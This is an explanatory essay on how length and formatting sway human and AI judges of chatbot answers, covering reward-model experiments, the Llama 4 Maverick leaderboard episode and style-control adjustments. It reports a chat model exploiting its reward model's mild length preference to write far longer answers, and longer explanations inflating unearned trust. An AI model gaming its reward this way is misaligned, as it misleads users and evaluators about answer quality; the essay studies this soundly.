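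In the most direct test, researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The tripled answer lost to the original more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 had written to be long and full of unrelated details also lost. When the researchers asked for detailed answers that covered every relevant aspect, these beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

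GPT-4 did not always reward length. But an answer that repeats itself three times is obviously defective, and the padding in ordinary AI answers is much easier to miss. In one example, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often AI judges make that mistake.

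They also had people judge some of the answers. The table shows how often three kinds of answer beat a reference answer written by GPT-4. In the two right-hand columns, each answer and its reference were in the same 200-word length range, such as 200 to 400 words.

| Instruction to the model | People, usual reference | GPT-4, usual reference | People, similar length | GPT-4, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
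| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did. With the usual reference, the detailed answers' win rate among people was 51 percentage points higher than the concise answers'. With references of similar length, the gap fell by about half, to 26 points.

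Hu and colleagues' own account is a reason not to call that half "length bias". If longer answers contain more information, matching the lengths also removes much of the difference in information, so we can't tell from the drop whether people had been rewarding information or length. The remaining half is also hard to interpret, because a 50-word answer could still be compared with a 190-word one.

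The account is also weak as an explanation of usefulness because its measure doesn't distinguish facts that a reader needs from facts that they don't. A paragraph on the chemistry of limescale would add information to the kettle answer without helping the reader clean the kettle. An invented fact could add as much information as a true one, though it should lower the answer's desirability if the judge notices. Even if raters reward information, they may reward more of it than is useful to end users.

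### What people ask for

PRISM participants wrote comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched these for requests about length. They found that 7% of participants asked at least once for a shorter answer, while 24% asked at least once for a longer one. Similarly, 12% praised brevity and 32% praised detail.

The software missed most of the requests, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples, so the true shares are probably higher. The models in the study also had a length limit. People who get 57 words and may well want more might ask for cuts if they got 700. We can therefore infer little from the counts about what users of current chatbots would say.

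Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating. The measure was the share of those conversations with a request for a shorter answer minus the share with a request for a longer one. For each standard deviation increase in this difference, a standard deviation of length was worth 0.78 fewer rating points. The relationship held for requests from earlier conversations alone, so it wasn't just that people complained about an answer they had already marked down.

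If the relationship is linear, somebody who asked for a shorter answer in every other conversation would give extra length about 6 points less than somebody who never did, which is enough to cancel the average preference for length. Few participants came close to this extreme, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that people who ask for shorter answers really want them. The relative importance people gave to general qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict how much weight they gave to length.

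This is evidence that part of the preference for length is a real taste, since people who say they prefer longer answers also choose them. It doesn't show that longer answers help those people more.

Tastes in length also seem more uniform than tastes in formatting. If people's tastes follow a bell curve, the spread that Chen and colleagues estimated implies that about 9% of PRISM participants would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. Caoui estimated that about 44% of arena users would prefer less bold text. The two figures come from different periods and from answers of very different lengths, and the share who want less text would probably be larger for today's longer answers. Individual PRISM participants also varied from one conversation to the next in how much they rewarded length, so a single setting for "short" or "long" may not suit even the same person every time.

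### The reader's time

The most obvious drawback of a longer answer is that it takes more time to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) estimated reading times for AI text using a model trained on records of people's eye movements. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles, keeping all the facts, and compared the predicted reading times of the originals and the rewrites.

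The AI rewrites averaged 496 words, compared with 511 for the originals, and their predicted reading time was 1.2% lower. But the predicted time per word was 1.6% higher, at 233 milliseconds instead of 230. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, and the rewrites that cut the most text tended to have the largest increases in time per word. Cutting a given share of the words therefore saves a slightly smaller share of the reading time.

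These differences are too small to matter to most readers, and they may not be real. The study used a model to predict reading times, and nobody read the articles for it. On texts that people had read, the model's predictions were typically off by 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, several times the difference between the two versions. Errors in both directions would largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but the model was trained on human writing and could be consistently wrong about AI text.

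The study is more useful for estimating how long extra words take to read. At 233 milliseconds per word, the 80-word kettle answer takes about 19 seconds and the 240-word answer about 56. The four extra points add about 19 seconds, and the padding adds about another 19. That is trivial for one answer, but less so for somebody who asks a chatbot dozens of questions a day.

Cekini and colleagues' rewrites also show that a language model doesn't have to be wordy. When instructed to cover the same facts and add nothing, it used slightly fewer words than the journalists had.

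Readers can avoid the extra reading by stopping early, but then they may miss something. Nielsen estimated in 2008 that visitors to web pages read half of the information only when a page had 111 words or fewer. People seem to read AI answers more closely than that. Still, someone who stopped after 100 words of the longer kettle answer would miss the warning about bleach, which may be the best reason to prefer that answer. Moving the warning to the top would help more than adding detail.

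### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

A longer answer can also make people trust it more than they should. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 179 people, who each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia questions.

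The researchers kept the model's answer to each question the same and varied the explanation that came with it. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement of confidence about nine words long. Each length had a version that sounded sure, one that sounded somewhat sure and one that sounded unsure.

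People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. To check whether this confidence was justified, the researchers calculated how often a participant would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

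The longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing whether people can tell them apart comes closer to measuring usefulness than any vote does. People probably took the length of an explanation as a sign that the model knew the answer.

The participants mostly didn't know the subjects, and they were instructed not to look anything up for the trivia questions. With a long explanation, an expert could find the mistake, and an ordinary user could check some of the claims. It may also teach people something about the subject, which the experiment didn't measure.

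The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, partly because the researchers chose some that the models were unsure about. Current models are right far more often on questions like these, so confidence in them is more often justified. But people still need a way to spot the remaining errors, which the length of the explanation didn't provide.

A few words about the model's uncertainty worked better. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with the model saying "I am not sure" when it was unsure, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But raters may not reward this. Chatbot Arena voters disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, so a short, honest "I am not sure" could lose to a long explanation that is wrong.

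## What happens when models and rankings follow the preference or correct for it

If voters prefer a long wrong explanation to an honest "I am not sure", a model trained on their votes will learn to write long explanations. The results of such training, and of adjusting leaderboards for length and formatting, also help test why voters have this preference. If they choose longer and more formatted answers because these are more useful, models trained on their votes should give better answers, and the adjustment should make a leaderboard worse at identifying good models. If the preference comes from how rating is done, training should make answers longer and tidier but no better, and the adjustment should make the leaderboard more accurate.

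It is hard to measure whether answers are better without relying on the same preference for length and formatting. Votes reflect that preference, and so do the ratings of AI judges that share the voters' tastes.

### How little data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatting. They started with a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4 and removed every pair in which either answer contained lists, bold text or another pattern they were studying. To the remaining 71,600 pairs they added a few in which the formatted answer always won. They then trained a reward model on the mixture and measured how often it preferred formatted answers to unformatted ones.

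| Pairs added | Bold answer wins | List answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 added pairs were enough to make the reward model, which had shown no preference about lists, clearly favor them. But the model had no other examples of lists to learn from, and the added pairs all favored lists. Real votes are much less consistent. On Compar:IA, having one standard deviation more bold text than the competing answer raises an answer's chance of winning to only about 54%.

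The preference then grew when the researchers used the reward models. In one test, a chat model wrote several answers to each question and the reward model picked the best. With the reward model trained to favor both bold and lists, the share of chosen answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates increased. Training the chat model on the reward models' choices also made its answers more formatted, even when the reward model's training data contained no biased pairs. The increase was largest when the chat model trained in rounds, writing new answers each time for the reward model to score. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can add a list more easily than it can improve the content of its answer.

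A few hundred votes that consistently favoured lists could therefore strongly affect a model, whatever the raters' reasons. The experiment didn't measure whether the formatted answers helped anyone.

### One chat model, three reward models

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA study that used real human comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the chat model Llama 3.3 70B separately with each of three reward models. The English reward model learned from comparisons of answers to general, scientific and coding questions. The multilingual one learned from comparisons in 13 other languages, made by a different vendor's raters. The third was NVIDIA's earlier reward model, based on the data for which the rating instructions ranked formatting third among the qualities of a good answer.

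The table gives averages per answer on WildBench, a set of 1,024 realistic prompts.

| | Before training | English | Multilingual | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 | 4,154 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Bold passages | 5.7 | 25.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 |
| List items | 11.0 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

With the English reward model, the chat model's answers became more than three times as long. In the comparisons used to train that reward model, the winning answers were only 9% to 19% longer than the losing ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the chat model exploited this mild preference for length and went far beyond any length the raters had rewarded. Their guidelines built on the earlier ones, which told raters to penalise unnecessary verbosity, but that instruction didn't prevent the increase.

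Much of the extra formatting came from the answers being longer. Per 1,000 characters, bold passages rose from 1.5 to 1.9, but list items fell from 2.9 to 2.2. Only headings grew much faster than the answers did. By contrast, NVIDIA's earlier reward model added only 10% to the length but multiplied the bold passages by about two and a half. Models can evidently learn to write longer answers and to format more heavily independently of each other.

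These habits are hard to predict from the training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra headings under the multilingual reward model to its data, in which winning answers had 263% more headings than losing ones. But the winning answers also had 76% more bold text, a bigger gap than in any of the English data, and the chat model's use of bold didn't change.

### Whether the answers got better

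All three reward models improved the chat model's benchmark scores. The chat model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, 80.7 with the earlier one and 69.8 with the multilingual one.

We would expect this order if longer, more formatted answers were more useful, but also if the marker, which on this benchmark is a language model, simply favors them. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, which is often used as a marker, chose answers with bold text 89.5% of the time and answers with lists 76% of the time. The gain from the multilingual reward model is more convincing because the answers got no longer and, apart from a few headings, no more formatted. The model seems to have learned something besides style from human comparisons.

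RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, varying the style of each, so the results don't depend on anyone's taste. When both answers were concise, the English reward model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was long, and to 54.9% when it was long and formatted. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3% and 76.7%.

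This is the clearest evidence that following the preference can do harm. The English reward model had learned from people to reward length so heavily that it could barely distinguish a short correct answer from a long incorrect one. Formatting did less damage than length. But RM-Bench creates these mismatches deliberately. JudgeBench also tests whether a model can recognise correct answers but doesn't set up such mismatches, and there the English reward model did better than the multilingual one (73.7% against 69.4%).

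Wang and colleagues defend some of the extra length. In their example, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music with letters. The original chat model gave a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English reward model, it added a guide to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composing. They point out that a user can skip unwanted sections more easily than ask for missing ones, and that beginners would benefit most. Many of the raters for general questions may have been beginners, since the project didn't require them to know the subjects.

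This answer's guide to the notation is partly wrong, and beginners are the least likely to notice, so that argument for a longer answer, though reasonable in general, doesn't apply here. The guide uses # and b for sharp and flat notes, but ABC notation uses ^ and _. It also describes the apostrophe as changing a note by a semitone, when it raises the note by an octave.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a company tuning a model for votes is Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. In its launch announcement, Meta reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model, which put it second on the leaderboard. The downloadable version was different and came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

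LMArena responded, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder reports that Maverick's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emojis.

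Meta's own materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In a longer version of the statement, quoted by AI News, Meta called the tested model a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LM Arena". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena didn't specifically forbid customised models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the uneven quality users were seeing on early problems at the services running the model.

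The tuned version of Maverick, which Surge AI and many others have cited as proof that formatting wins votes, fell only from second place to fifth when LMArena's style control was on. If length and formatting fully explained its rank, the adjustment should have brought it much closer to the released version's 32nd place.

Something else probably helped. Style control didn't cover emojis or a chatty tone, which Chen and colleagues added to the formula in a separate analysis that month. The formula may also have underestimated the effect of unusually heavy formatting, or the tuned version may have given better answers. Ranks can also exaggerate the gap, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. The published material includes no test of whether users got more done with one version than the other.

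LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a model ranked before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If that turns out to be false, Arena removes the model. Companies can still test several anonymous variants, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests, so a company could still pick the variant with the most popular formatting, as long as it released that one.

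### How far the rankings move

Adjusting for style has changed rankings noticeably from the start. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that, with the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models in 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts.

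Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models on Compar:IA by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

These moves look surprisingly large next to the modest effect of formatting on any one vote. The reason is that small differences in score separate many of the models. Compar:IA's scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which the 19% higher odds that go with one standard deviation more bold text are worth about 30 points:

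400 × log₁₀(1.19) ≈ 30

A model that usually uses that much more bold than its rivals loses those 30 points under the adjustment, and may fall below a group of models with similar scores. A drop of 20 places can therefore reflect a small difference in how often people prefer the model. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw scores with those adjusted for formatting alone, the two gave different expected winners in only 5.3% of the contests.

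### Comparing the rankings with benchmarks

If the preference for formatting is an artefact, correcting for it should bring an arena's ranking closer to other measures of how good the models are. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven capability benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the arena and the benchmark put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

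| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
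| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven. These results aren't independent, because they use the same votes and many of the same models, and the Epoch index is itself built from benchmark scores. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than seven coin flips all landing the same chosen way, which would happen less than 1% of the time. None of the differences is statistically decisive on its own. For the Epoch index, the change is −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054.

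Removing formatting shows no sign of making the ranking a better guide to capability, and for the Epoch index the data rule out more than a small improvement. On most benchmarks, the fuller adjustment lowered the correlation more than removing formatting did. That drop can't be attributed to length alone, because the adjustment also removes several features of language.

The comparison also misses some notable cases. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but the researchers couldn't check it because neither model had a matching score in the Epoch index. Other changes looked less sensible, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 15th to 27th while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed fourth.

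By contrast, the formatting-adjusted ranking was slightly closer than the raw one to the rankings of another arena, LMArena, in all four comparisons, though again the difference was not decisive. But LMArena also records what people like, so agreement with it is no better as a check on usefulness.

### Why benchmarks are an imperfect check

Capability benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve hard problems. Scores on GPQA's science questions, for example, don't depend on how easy the explanation is to follow. Nearly every model on Compar:IA can probably explain how to descale a kettle, but a model's advanced mathematics score is a poor guide to whether someone following its instructions will find the next step.

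If formatting helps readers, an arena that rewards it measures something the benchmarks leave out. The raw ranking could then be the better guide to helpfulness even if it agreed less with the benchmarks. But the companies that build capable models may also be the ones that train them to produce attractive layouts. Formatting would then correlate with capability, and correcting for it would lower the ranking's agreement with the benchmarks even if formatting didn't help readers.

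The slightly higher correlations for the raw ranking are therefore weak evidence that voters reward usefulness, but stronger evidence against the simpler claim that style control reveals the models' true ability.

### What the adjustment removes

Suppose two models give equally accurate answers, but one uses more bold text and wins 54% of their contests. Style control might rank them as tied. The votes and the formula would be the same whether the bold text made answers easier to use or voters merely liked the look, but the tie is correct only in the second case. In the first, the adjustment removes a lead the model deserved.

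Adjusting for length has the same problem. An adjustment that removes the long kettle answer's credit for padding also removes some of its credit for warning about bleach.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique as style control to correct for the position of answers. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons and found that voters in these favoured the answer on the left, so it added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to absorb the advantage, according to its changelog. Correcting for position removes no information about quality, but correcting for formatting may, because formatting can make an answer more useful and being on the left can't.

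The dilemma is a little less severe than it sounds, because the formula adjusts for the amount of formatting, not for how well it is used. It removes the average advantage that goes with a certain amount of bold text. A model that uses bold only where it helps should win more votes than the formula predicts from that amount, and keep that advantage in its adjusted score, while a model that scatters the same amount at random should win fewer. A developer aiming for the top of an adjusted leaderboard still has a reason to format well, but much less reason to add more formatting.

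### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side and say what the adjustment removes. Readers could then see how much a model's standing depends on presentation without first deciding whether presentation is part of quality. GPT-5.3, for example, moves from 47th to first between the two rankings, and either rank alone would make its place seem more certain than it is.

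Someone who uses a chatbot without asking for a particular style may care most about the raw ranking, since it reflects how people reacted to the answers as the models wrote them. Someone who always asks for short answers without bullets has more reason to look at the adjusted ranking.

Publishing two rankings has drawbacks. A company can advertise whichever position is more flattering, and most visitors will probably look only at the ranking that appears first, so the choice of default still matters.

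Arena's text leaderboard and Compar:IA now both show the adjusted ranking by default, though Arena went back to unadjusted scores for web search. The raw rankings are also available, and Zilinskas and colleagues used both the raw and adjusted Arena rankings from July 2026 in their comparison.

In September 2025, Arena also began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. If carelessness causes the preference for formatting, the coefficients for bold and lists should be smaller without those votes. Arena could check this by fitting the formula with and without them.

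Its newest leaderboards rely less on votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks. It uses signals such as whether people download the resulting file, express disapproval or have to try again. A retry is better evidence that an answer failed than a vote cast before anyone has used the answer. A download is more ambiguous, since people may save a report that looks good before they have read it.
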